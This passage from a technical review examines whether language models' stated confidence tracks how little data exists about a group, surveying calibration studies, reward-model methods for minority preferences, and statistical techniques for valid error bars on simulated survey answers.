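| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.7% | 71.4 | 87% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.6% | 81.9 | 92% |

Qwen answered about one question in ten correctly and HCX SEED one in three, but their confidence was almost the same. The Korean models had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because they answered more questions correctly, not because they were less confident than the other models. When the models reasoned before answering, implied confidence fell to 90% for HCX SEED and 87% for Qwen, which was still several times Qwen's accuracy.

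Little of this research covers languages with scarce text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) includes some, and for one model gives calibration errors of 23.9 points in English, 41.2 in Arabic and 49.7 in Bengali. However, the model's accuracy in Bengali was 0.1%, so low that the model may have failed to answer in the required form. The published Brier score for Bengali, 0.12, also conflicts with the calibration error. If both use the same confidence values, the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error, which is 0.25. I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison between languages.

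### Confidence that falls too little

In other experiments, models did lower their confidence when a task got harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. On the hardest version, with a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, which was well below their usual level but far above the true probability of 9.6%.

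The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, which they defined by the best achievable chance of success. For models without built-in reasoning, the slope averaged 0.73. When the achievable chance fell by 10 points, overconfidence grew by about 7, so confidence fell by only about 3. For reasoning models the slope averaged 0.17, which means that confidence fell by about 8 of the 10 points. (This reading assumes that the guesses stay close to the best possible, which they mostly did.)

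Newer models may therefore adjust their confidence to difficulty much better than the older models tested in most of these studies. But LifeEval states the margin in the question, so the wording shows that a one-year margin is harder to meet than a twenty-year one. A question about what a small community thinks of divorce contains no such cue, so the model has to detect its own lack of information about that community.

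In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) examined how models' confidence changes when a question mentions a patient's identity. They took 2,364 American medical exam questions and added a sentence saying that the patient was, for example, homosexual, Muslim or both. This sentence was not meant to affect the correct answer. They asked each of nine models every question ten times and measured confidence by how much the ten answers agreed.

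Calling the patient homosexual lowered the nine models' accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and their confidence by 2.2. For GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy fell by 3.05 points and confidence by only 0.13, so a clinic using confidence to decide which cases a doctor should check would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy. Brier scores got worse for all nine models, by 3% to 32%. Testoni and Calixto conclude that the models register a change in the input but don't lower their confidence enough to stay calibrated.

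That explanation fits GPT-4.1-mini well, but it can't be complete, because in three of the nine models confidence fell by more than accuracy and the Brier score still got worse. Those models may have become less confident on questions they were getting right. Part of the increase in Brier scores also has nothing to do with calibration, because a fairly accurate model's score usually gets worse when it makes more mistakes, even if it is well calibrated.

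One of the errors shows that a model can be confident even when it is wrong about a group. In a version of the test without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the patient was homosexual, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and remained highly confident. A model could make the same kind of error about a group's values, since a stereotype can supply a definite answer when the model has little other information.

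### Confidence that falls for the wrong reason

Even a drop in confidence of the right size is of little use if something other than missing knowledge causes it. Language is an obvious possible cause. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer the same exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in each answer. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% in the other languages. Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, as its error rate over all questions was 19% in English and 22% to 24% in the other languages.

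How often GPT-4o sounded certain in a language had little to do with how often it was right. It used strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, although Mandarin was its least accurate language. In Japanese it mostly used weak phrases, yet it was about as accurate as in German. This matches linguists' findings that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers and Mandarin speakers hedge less. Bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so a translated "I think" doesn't convey the same doubt in both languages. A researcher who compared such phrases across languages would partly be measuring differences in how people customarily hedge. All five languages have plenty of text, so the study provides no evidence about languages with little.

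Refusals may not track data scarcity either. In the MSQA test, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 39% of the time and was wrong 22% of the time, whereas GPT-5.5 declined 2% of the time and was wrong 43%. Declining is a reasonable way to express doubt, but Claude's scores dropped sharply in Chinese and Thai and stayed high in Indonesian. The published scores don't separate refusals by language, but if refusals caused the drop, they didn't track scarcity, because there is far more text in Chinese than in Indonesian.

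Role-play is another source of misleading confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to act as particular kinds of people and estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer. The models then answered the questions separately. They reported more confidence when playing an expert than a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave lower estimates when they played women, while GPT-4o's estimates barely varied with gender, race or age.

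Whether this is a mistake is debatable, because a model that plays a layman and reports low confidence is portraying the layman accurately, even though it understates the accuracy of its own answers. But researchers studying values who ask a model to answer as a Zimbabwean farmer can't safely treat its confidence as a measure of how accurate its answers about Zimbabwean farmers are. The number may only reflect the model's prediction of how confident such a farmer would sound.

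### The missing experiment

Testing whether model confidence falls where data is scarce would require many groups and survey results that no tested model could have memorised. The World Values Survey has the right form, but its published waves are too old, so the experiment would need a new wave or another survey published after the models' training ended. The experiment should also include some groups that had never been surveyed before.

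Researchers would ask about each group in the third person, without role-play. For example, they might tell the model that a survey has interviewed 1,000 adults in Zimbabwe, then ask for the percentage who think divorce is never justifiable and an interval with a 90% chance of containing the published figure. They would ask about every group in several languages to separate the effect of the group from that of the language. They could also use LifeEval's method and ask the model for a single estimate and the probability that it is within 5, 10 or 20 points of the published figure.

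The prompt should state the sample size because survey results contain sampling error. *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, had 85 men and 120 women in its comparison by gender, and even smaller samples for some ethnic minorities. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 6 percentage points, and its intervals of plus or minus 10 points contain the true share 90% of the time. Those intervals would contain the published result 89% of the time for a sample of 1,000, but only 78% for a sample of 85. A model not told the sample size would therefore look overconfident about small groups, even if its intervals were well calibrated to the true share.

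Studies should record refusals too. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) notes that some models drop out of polling tests because they decline to give percentages, which may leave the most overconfident models in the comparison. If a model declines more often for groups with little training data, that is a sign of good calibration that an analysis of intervals alone would miss.

Overall coverage would not settle the matter. In a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a method that knew only how hard each question was, and ignored the answer, had a calibration error of just 0.01. It also separated right from wrong answers well. In the same way, a model could widen its intervals for questions about religion and narrow them for questions about work, treat all countries alike, and still reach 90% coverage overall. The analysis should therefore relate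 coverage to the data available on each group, for instance with a logistic regression:

log-odds that the interval contains the result = question effect + b₁ × text + b₂ × surveys + b₃ × ratings + c₁ × distance from the average group + c₂ × disagreement

The experiment could measure text by the number of pages about the group, preferably counting its members' own writing separately, surveys by the number published earlier, and ratings by the number of people from the group in preference datasets. These measures tend to rise together, so the sample needs groups in which they diverge, as they do in Zimbabwe. If coverage varies by about 10 points between comparable countries for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, an experiment with 66 countries and 50 questions each could reliably detect a coverage gap of about eight points between the better- and worse-documented halves. Estimating the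 effect of each measure separately would take more groups.

When a model has little data, even intervals that are right overall will miss the most unusual groups. Controlling for typicality, or how far a group is from the average, therefore helps to isolate the effect of the amount of data. But if little-documented groups are more unusual than the model allows for, its intervals for them are too narrow, and the control would hide that. Researchers should run the regression with and without the control, and use the version without it to judge whether users can trust the intervals.

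A second regression should use interval width as its outcome, because coverage alone doesn't show whether a model widened its intervals. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 6 points for well-documented groups and 12 for little-documented ones, and it gives intervals of plus or minus 10 points for the well-documented groups.

| Interval for little-documented groups | Coverage for those groups | Interpretation |
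|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 60% | Confidence does not fall |
| ±15 points | 79% | Confidence falls too little |
| ±20 points | 90% | Confidence falls by the right amount |
| ±20 points in one prompt language, ±10 in another | 90% or 60% | Confidence falls for the wrong reason |

The last row applies only if the estimates are equally accurate in both languages. If they are less accurate in one, wider intervals in that language are justified.

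If coverage stays near 90% at every level of data, and intervals are wider where errors are larger, that would be good evidence that the model's confidence is appropriate. Coverage that falls as text, surveys or ratings become scarcer would be evidence against it. Coverage of 60% for every group would mean that the model is overconfident regardless of how much data a group has. Equal widths can also be appropriate. If models predict everyday norms poorly even in rich countries, as the results of Eriksson and colleagues suggest, their intervals should be wide for Swedes too.

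*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) finds that the question and the demographic group alone partly predict how well a model will estimate American opinion. Comparing the model's own intervals with those from a simple formula based on these two factors would also show whether the model's confidence is worth asking for. If the formula gives better intervals, users should rely on it instead.

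Querying the models would cost little. Asseri and Asseri paid about $5.50 for 288,000 answers. The main expense would be interviewing enough people in groups that surveys usually miss. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, left out many comparisons involving small groups because the survey it used couldn't support them. It also suggests that models may know least about those same groups. An experiment that relied on existing national samples would have the same gap.

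## Do models trained on human preferences register which groups they have hardly heard from?

Developers use preference ratings to train a separate reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

An ordinary reward model keeps no record of who gave the ratings or how many came from each group, so its scores can't show less certainty for a group that gave few ratings. Some newer reward models express uncertainty, but in most of them it represents disagreement among raters. Those that account for scarce ratings do so for individual raters rather than groups.

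### One score for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores u(A) and u(B) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The predicted chance that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If many people compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

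Suppose a health assistant can phrase some advice bluntly (A) or tactfully (B), and developers collect 100 ratings. The majority gives 95 of them and prefers A 80% of the time. A minority gives the other five and always prefers B. So 76 ratings favour A, which gives a pooled probability of 0.76 and a score gap of about 1.15. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to be blunt with everyone.

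The gap would be the same with 95,000 ratings from the majority and 5,000 from the minority, or if there were no minority and everyone preferred A 76% of the time. Four raters who split three to one would produce almost the same gap, 1.10, so the gap doesn't distinguish a divided public from a tiny sample. With a uniform prior, the minority's five ratings are compatible with it favouring A in anywhere from 0.4% to 46% of its choices. The minority probably does prefer tact, but the score doesn't reflect that preference or the uncertainty about its strength.

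The ranking also depends on who happened to give ratings. B would score higher only if the minority supplied more than 37.5% of them. A reward model processes the question as well as the answers, so it could learn different scores for the minority if its members wrote in another language or mentioned their religion. But it would have only five ratings from which to learn those scores, and it would still output a single number.

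Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two answers and every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by their Borda count. The Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average probability that people prefer an answer to each of the others. It doesn't account for how much each person cares.

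Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose the well-off users make up 80% and each loses one unit of benefit from the mention, while everyone else gains ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, yet 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the mention. The researchers also proved that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

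### What a forced choice can't reveal

Even the statement that the majority prefers A 80% of the time is ambiguous. Each member might choose A sometimes and B at other times, or 80% of them might always choose A and the rest always B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which of these possibilities the data can distinguish.

A preference for A counts as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Each rater has an average answer m, the mean of their answers if they were asked the same question many times. Three numbers describe the population: μ, the mean of m across raters; τ, the variance of m across raters, which measures lasting disagreement; and α, the share of responses that express no preference. Raters who have no preference but must choose are assumed to pick A or B with equal probability, so the share of choices for A is (1 +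 μ)/2.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. Every combination that satisfies these two conditions fits the data equally well:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the health example, μ is 0.52, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.48 and τ anything from 0 to 0.73. The table gives four populations that would each produce 76 choices for A out of 100.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would decline to choose | Lasting disagreement (τ) |
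|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 76% of the time | 36% | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 95% prefer A 80% of the time, 5% always prefer B | 36% | 30% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 52% always prefer A, 48% have no preference | 36% | 24% | 48% | 0.25 |
| 76% always prefer A, 24% always prefer B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |

Developers can find τ by asking the same rater twice, because the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly τ/2. They can find α by letting raters decline to choose. They need both values to decide whether to treat a disagreement as noise and average it out, personalise the answers, or ask people more questions.

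These results describe what unlimited data could show, so having little data about a small group adds further uncertainty. Saravanan and colleagues also give sample sizes that guarantee the right decision. For one question, with 95% certainty and values of τ and α at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds, their formula requires about 15,000 repeated pairs. This bound is cautious, since at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 ratings with the option to decline, alongside 512 ordinary choices, were enough in their simulations. Five ratings are far too few in either case. Repeated pairs would also show only that lasting disagreement exists, not which group dissents.

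Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, try to recover the populations behind such percentages. In their example, a model gives equal probabilities that a Van Gogh painting will make a viewer content or sad. This forecast is perfectly calibrated whether half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content while the other half see a distant home and feel sad, or every viewer is torn between the two feelings.

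Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO) trains a model to list the beliefs people hold about a question, estimate how common each one is, and predict how its holders would answer. For each recorded choice, Bayes' rule assigns most of the credit to the beliefs that best explain it. Group labels help during training, but they would capture only part of the disagreement. In the health example, knowing whether a rater belongs to the 95% majority or the 5% minority removes only about 14% of the uncertainty about that rater's choice, because most of the disagreement is within the majority.

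With the larger of two base models, BGPO predicted groups' answers on GlobalOpinionQA, the benchmark of Pew and World Values Survey questions, more accurately than the best competing method. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from each group's answers was 0.045, compared with 0.058 for the competitor. For the worst-predicted group, the figures were 0.052 and 0.067. However, the worst-predicted group may not be the one with the least data, and a low divergence doesn't show that the listed beliefs are the real ones.

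Saravanan and colleagues showed that one choice per person isn't enough to tell whether people are divided into firm camps or are individually wavering. BGPO therefore has to rely on the group labels, a penalty for long lists and the model's own estimate of which beliefs are plausible, and that estimate is in doubt for a little-documented group. Li and colleagues checked the recovered beliefs only on synthetic images with known rules. Rare beliefs are also easy to miss, although BGPO takes steps to find them. A belief held by 5% of people turns up in a sample of eight answers only about a third of the time. BGPO represents disagreement and people's own indecision but not the model's ignorance, because when it reports that 5% of people hold a belief, it doesn't report how many people that figure is based on.

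### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, was the origin of much of this work. It gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one score. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that people value the answer very differently.

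"Distributional Preference Learning" tests a method that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It uses an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model was not told which was which. Differences between answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data indicates that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria. The paper also reports results on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for a second version of the method that judged each answer by a very low percentile of its scores instead of the average.

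Using a low percentile gives weight to the people who like an answer least, which might protect a minority. But the spread does not widen when ratings are scarce, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that they are not modelling uncertainty from limited data. A perfectly trained version would give the same spread for group A, with its 2,000 answers, and group B, with its eight. They also could not have checked calibration by group on this dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the dataset's 169,352 comparisons come from just 115 people, and it does not record who made each one.

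Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a predicted choice. In the health example, a gap of 0.71 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts 76% for A, and so does a gap of 7.1 with a standard deviation of 10.

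Their solution is to add two fixed thresholds, or anchors, and ask whether each answer clears them. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and 90% of judgements put an answer above the first and 30% above the second. On a bell curve, the first threshold then lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the second 0.52 above it. Since the thresholds are 1 apart, the standard deviation is 1 / (1.28 + 0.52) ≈ 0.55, and the mean is 0.55 × 1.28 ≈ 0.71.

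Fang and colleagues took these judgements from another reward model or an AI judge, not from a population, so that model's standards set the scale. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to represent people whose standards the model may not have learned.

The method improved calibration overall, but not in every case. After training on one dataset with split votes, the best anchored model had a Brier score of 0.141 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 0.169 for an ordinary model. With a different training set and benchmark, an anchored model scored 0.239 and the ordinary one 0.236. Fang and colleagues report these scores for whole benchmarks rather than for groups, and the method's spread, like that of distributional preference learning, represents only disagreement.

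### Raters who have given few ratings

Other researchers start from the individual rater, where scarcity is easier to see. People use rating scales differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates a separate conversion for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

He then applies partial pooling, so a rater with few ratings gets a slope and offset close to the average for all raters. "Calibration" in the paper's title means adjusting scores to each person's scale, not calibrating uncertainty.

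Raj tested the method on PRISM. With one conversion for everyone, predicted ratings had a root mean squared error of 25.5 points on the 0–100 scale. Separate conversions reduced the error to 23.7 without pooling and to 23.3 with pooling. The pooled error is 8.6% lower than the error with one conversion. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which capture how generous or strict each rater is.

PEBS uses the uncertainty in each estimate to set how far to pull it towards the average, but it doesn't report the error bar that the same formula could supply. It also can't change which of two answers it predicts a person will prefer when the slope is positive, as it was for all but one of PRISM's 1,394 raters. For the minority in the health example, it might estimate that they give low ratings in general, but it would still predict that they prefer A.

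Pooling made predictions worse for 28% of raters. For raters with about three ratings, predictions were worse than under the common conversion, and the method became reliably useful only at five ratings. Raj warns that pooling pulls hardest on people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations. He recommends a separate audit of minority raters where unusual views matter, but does not report one.

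Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, come closer to representing ignorance. Their method, VRF, learns a few preference styles that all users share, such as a taste for short or formal answers, and describes each user as a mixture of them. The description is a bell curve with its own width. Each comparison contributes an estimate with some variance, and the combined variance is

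1 / (sum of 1/variance over the user's comparisons)

If each comparison alone gives a width of 1, four together give 0.5 and sixteen give 0.25. The width shrinks as ratings accumulate, as a measure of ignorance should, but it also reflects how varied a user's tastes are. In one illustration from PRISM, a user with three consistent comparisons had a width of 0.75, and a user with ten comparisons across five styles had 0.56. The widths alone don't show which user needed more questions.

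VRF moves a prediction towards 50% when the styles in a user's mixture favour different answers. For example, a score gap of 1.15 would normally give a prediction of 76%, but if the gaps for the individual styles have a variance of 4, VRF predicts 67%. The width of the user's bell curve affects this step only indirectly, through the weights on the styles. A user with three ratings could therefore still get a confident prediction if almost all the weight falls on one style.

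Lee and colleagues did test calibration. On PRISM, VRF reduced the expected calibration error from 0.084 for an ordinary reward model to 0.027. On a dataset of summaries, the error fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 training comparisons per user but rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150. That pattern fits the idea that representing uncertainty helps most when data is scarce, though two settings are thin evidence. (Accuracy barely improved. VRF predicted 62% of PRISM choices correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary model.)

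These errors are averages over whole datasets, so they could hide poor calibration for a small group. PRISM has hardly enough data to test calibration for such a group. Its 12 Middle Eastern raters, at the dataset's median of 19 comparisons each, supply about 230 comparisons. Chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy for this group by about three percentage points, as large as VRF's whole calibration error.

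### Training for rare preferences

Personalised reward models can still favour people whose preferences are common. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias using two datasets with constructed minorities. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, it is made up of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. These groups are defined by rare preferences and need not match any religion, language or country.

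The method first trains a general model, then a specialist model for each minority group. A single final model learns to reproduce the score gap of whichever specialist fits the user, so it needs no group labels once it is in use. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
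| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| Extra weight on minority ratings | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The ordinary model did far worse than chance for the DSP minority, which suggests it was applying the majority's preferences to people who hold different ones. PAFO largely corrected this while barely worsening results for the majority. Simply giving minority ratings more weight achieved most of the same gain for minorities.

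PAFO represents differences between users but doesn't measure its uncertainty about them, and the main results cover accuracy and fairness, not calibration. Accuracy could improve while calibration gets worse. If a specialist is trained on only the five ratings from the health example, all for B, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the score gap grows. A gap of 2 gives those five choices a combined probability of 53%, and a gap of 5 gives them 97%. With a uniform prior, five unanimous ratings would justify only an 86% probability that the next one favours B. A specialist trained for long enough on so little data would predict B with near certainty, and the final model would learn to reproduce that prediction.

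### Who supplies the ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values, talked to chatbots about topics they chose and rated the replies. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. No other country has such a sample, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants overall are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

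The researchers also simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing their favourite of 21 language models, then checked how well each choice suited everyone else. Panels of white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels. But their choices left non-white participants worse off.

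Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is larger, and a smaller share of it is in English. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The paper's nationally representative samples of 15,000 people in these countries come from a separate survey. The comparisons came from annotators hired through a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The survey samples also matched their countries on education and region.

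If the five countries supplied equal numbers of annotators, each would have about 720, and a minority that makes up 0.7% of a country would supply about five. At the median of 67 comparisons per person, those five would produce about 335. A model that counted comparisons would treat this as a fair amount of data, although it comes from only five people, all paid labellers. In India, the project used Hindi and English, so speakers of other Indian languages could take part only if they also knew one of these.

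Raters also can't express a preference for an answer that nobody shows them. In the paper's example, a chatbot user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but raters who see only secular replies can't express that difference. The researchers had 21 models each write sets of four replies to everyday requests. On average, 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

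They then tested what reward signals models could learn from such replies, using an AI judge to choose the replies that best fitted a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies barely moved towards those values, beating their untuned versions only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied replies to the same prompts won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Collecting more ratings of the original replies would not have closed that gap. An error bar based on the number of ratings would have narrowed even though the ratings still didn't reveal the preference.

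## How can a model's estimate for a group be given valid error bars?

Simulated survey answers can create the same false precision as extra ratings of unvaried replies. Suppose 40% of a group would say yes to a question, but a model that plays the group's members says yes 60% of the time. A researcher who collects k simulated answers and treats them as real would calculate the usual 95% interval:

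simulated share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / k)

Each further answer narrows the interval around 60%, which is the model's figure, and makes it less likely to reach 40%.

| Simulated answers | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | 62% |
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 41% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | practically 0% |

The formula accounts for chance variation among the simulated answers but not for the difference between the model and the group. We can learn how large that difference usually is only by comparing the model's answers with those of real people, so every method for making valid error bars needs some human data.

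### How many people a model is worth

The shares of 40% and 60% come from an illustration in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, by Huang, Wu and Wang. In their run, intervals from six or fewer simulated answers were too wide to be useful, and intervals from about 18 or more missed the truth. Their remedy is to stop simulating early enough that the random error of a small sample leaves room for the model's own error. They find the stopping point as follows:

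1. Take m questions that real people from the population have already answered, and have the model simulate many answers to each.
2. For every k, form an interval for each question from its first k simulated answers.
3. Calculate the miss rate G(k), the share of questions on which this interval misses the average human answer.
4. Keep the largest k for which the miss rate is at most half the target error α, both at k and at every smaller size.
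5. Simulate k answers to the new question and report the interval they give.

For 95% intervals, α is 5%, so the miss rate must be at most 2.5%. The limit is half of α because the human average comes from a sample and may differ slightly from the population's true value. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average has about an even chance of lying even further out, in which case the interval misses it too. The observed miss rate could therefore be as low as half the real one. Every smaller size must also pass, which keeps the procedure from accepting a large k that passed by luck.

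The intervals also have to be wider than usual. An ordinary 95% interval centred on the wrong value contains the truth less than 95% of the time at any sample size, so Huang, Wu and Wang multiply the width by √C, and use C = 2 in their experiments. They prove that coverage is then at least about

1 − α − √(2/m)

The last term is large unless there are many questions. A nominal 95% interval is guaranteed 86% coverage with 231 questions, but only 50% with ten. Actual coverage can be much higher than the guarantee.

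The selected k also measures how good the model is. The model can be pictured as a fixed panel of people drawn at random from the population, one of whom answers each request. Unlimited requests would reveal the panel's average exactly, but that average would still differ from the population's, as any small sample's does. If a model's errors on yes-or-no questions stay within 20 percentage points 95% of the time, it does about as well as a panel of 23, because a random sample of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 points. For large C, k/C is approximately the size of this panel.

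Huang, Wu and Wang tested eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5 mini, on 385 questions about Americans' opinions and 412 school mathematics questions. They repeatedly split the questions at random, using 60% to choose k and the rest to check the intervals. The estimated miss rates were close to or below the targets. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth the most people, about 58. On the mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils' answers, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

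These head counts are probably too generous. The proofs that link k/C to a number of people cover yes-or-no questions and different interval formulas from the one used in the experiments, which gives wider intervals because it adds an allowance for small samples. Wider intervals miss less often, so a larger k can pass. The intervals in the experiments are valid mostly because they are so wide. The head count of 58 people, for example, corresponds to 116 simulated answers. If those answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the study's scale from −1 to 1, the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 0.55. A real sample of 58 people would have a margin of 0.13, and a sample with a margin of 0.55 would contain about three people. For the mathematics questions, 40 simulated answers give an interval of at least plus or minus 52 percentage points, which rules out very little.

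### Measuring the error directly

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) simulate as many answers as possible and use earlier surveys to estimate the model's error. For each earlier question, they subtract the simulated average from the human one. In the simplest version, 19 such gaps are enough for a 90% interval. To get its two ends, they add the lowest gap and the highest gap to the new simulated average. If the gaps ranged from −25 to +5 points and the new simulated average was 60%, the interval would be 35% to 65%.

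This method works if the new gap is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It then has a 5% chance of being the smallest, a 5% chance of being the largest, and a 90% chance of falling between the others. A 95% interval needs at least 39 earlier gaps. This version predicts a survey's result, while a fuller version predicts the population's true value and widens the interval to account for sampling error. Unlike the sample-size method, this method can also shift the interval, which helps if a model consistently makes a population look too liberal or too religious.

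Tan and Zrnic tested the fuller version on Americans' feelings towards social and political groups, measured from 0 to 100. They used simulated respondents from GPT-3.5, took the gaps from a 2016 survey and predicted 33 averages for 2020. The intervals contained 97% of the averages, against a target of 85%, and had a median width of 30 points. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained 3%. The test was favourable because the 2016 survey had asked the same kinds of respondents about the same social and political groups, and no such earlier data exist for respondents from a group that has never been surveyed.

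### Correcting predictions with a few interviews

If researchers can interview some members of the group, they can correct the model on the very question they care about. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many predictions with a few human answers:

estimate = average prediction for N people + average of (answer − prediction) for n interviewed people

For example, a census records the age, sex and education of 10,000 adults in a community, and a model predicts from these details that 60% would say yes to a survey question. Interviewers ask 100 of the adults, chosen at random. The model predicts 58% for these 100, but 40% say yes. The correction is −18 points, which lowers the estimate for the community from 60% to 42%.

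The model's overall bias cancels out. If it had predicted 10 points more for everyone, the first average would be 10 points higher and the correction 10 points lower. The result differs from the interviews' 40% because the model's predicted share of yes answers happened to be slightly lower among the 100 adults interviewed than in the whole community.

The error bar comes from the variance of the estimate, which is approximately

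variance of predictions / N + variance of (answer − prediction) / n

When N is very large, only the second term matters. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains that well-scaled predictions that account for a share R² of the variation in answers make n interviews as precise as n/(1 − R²) interviews without predictions. With an R² of 0.10, 100 interviews would be as precise as 111, and the eight respondents from group B would be equivalent to about nine. With an R² of 0.40, those figures would rise to 167 and about 13. Demographic details usually predict people's values poorly, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

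Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, one of opinions and one of health. They took the extra people from a large census survey. With statistical models trained on survey answers, estimates of averages were as precise as if the samples had been about 7% to 12% larger. Language models gave smaller gains. The method requires the interviewed people and the census records to represent the same population. It can't show that the interviewed people are representative, so interviewing English-speaking crowdworkers would bias the corrected estimate towards their views.

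The correction can also make an estimate less precise if the predictions are poor. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. The study had 100 human answers for each of three American survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the models' estimates were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the prompting or training method. With the weighted correction, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%.

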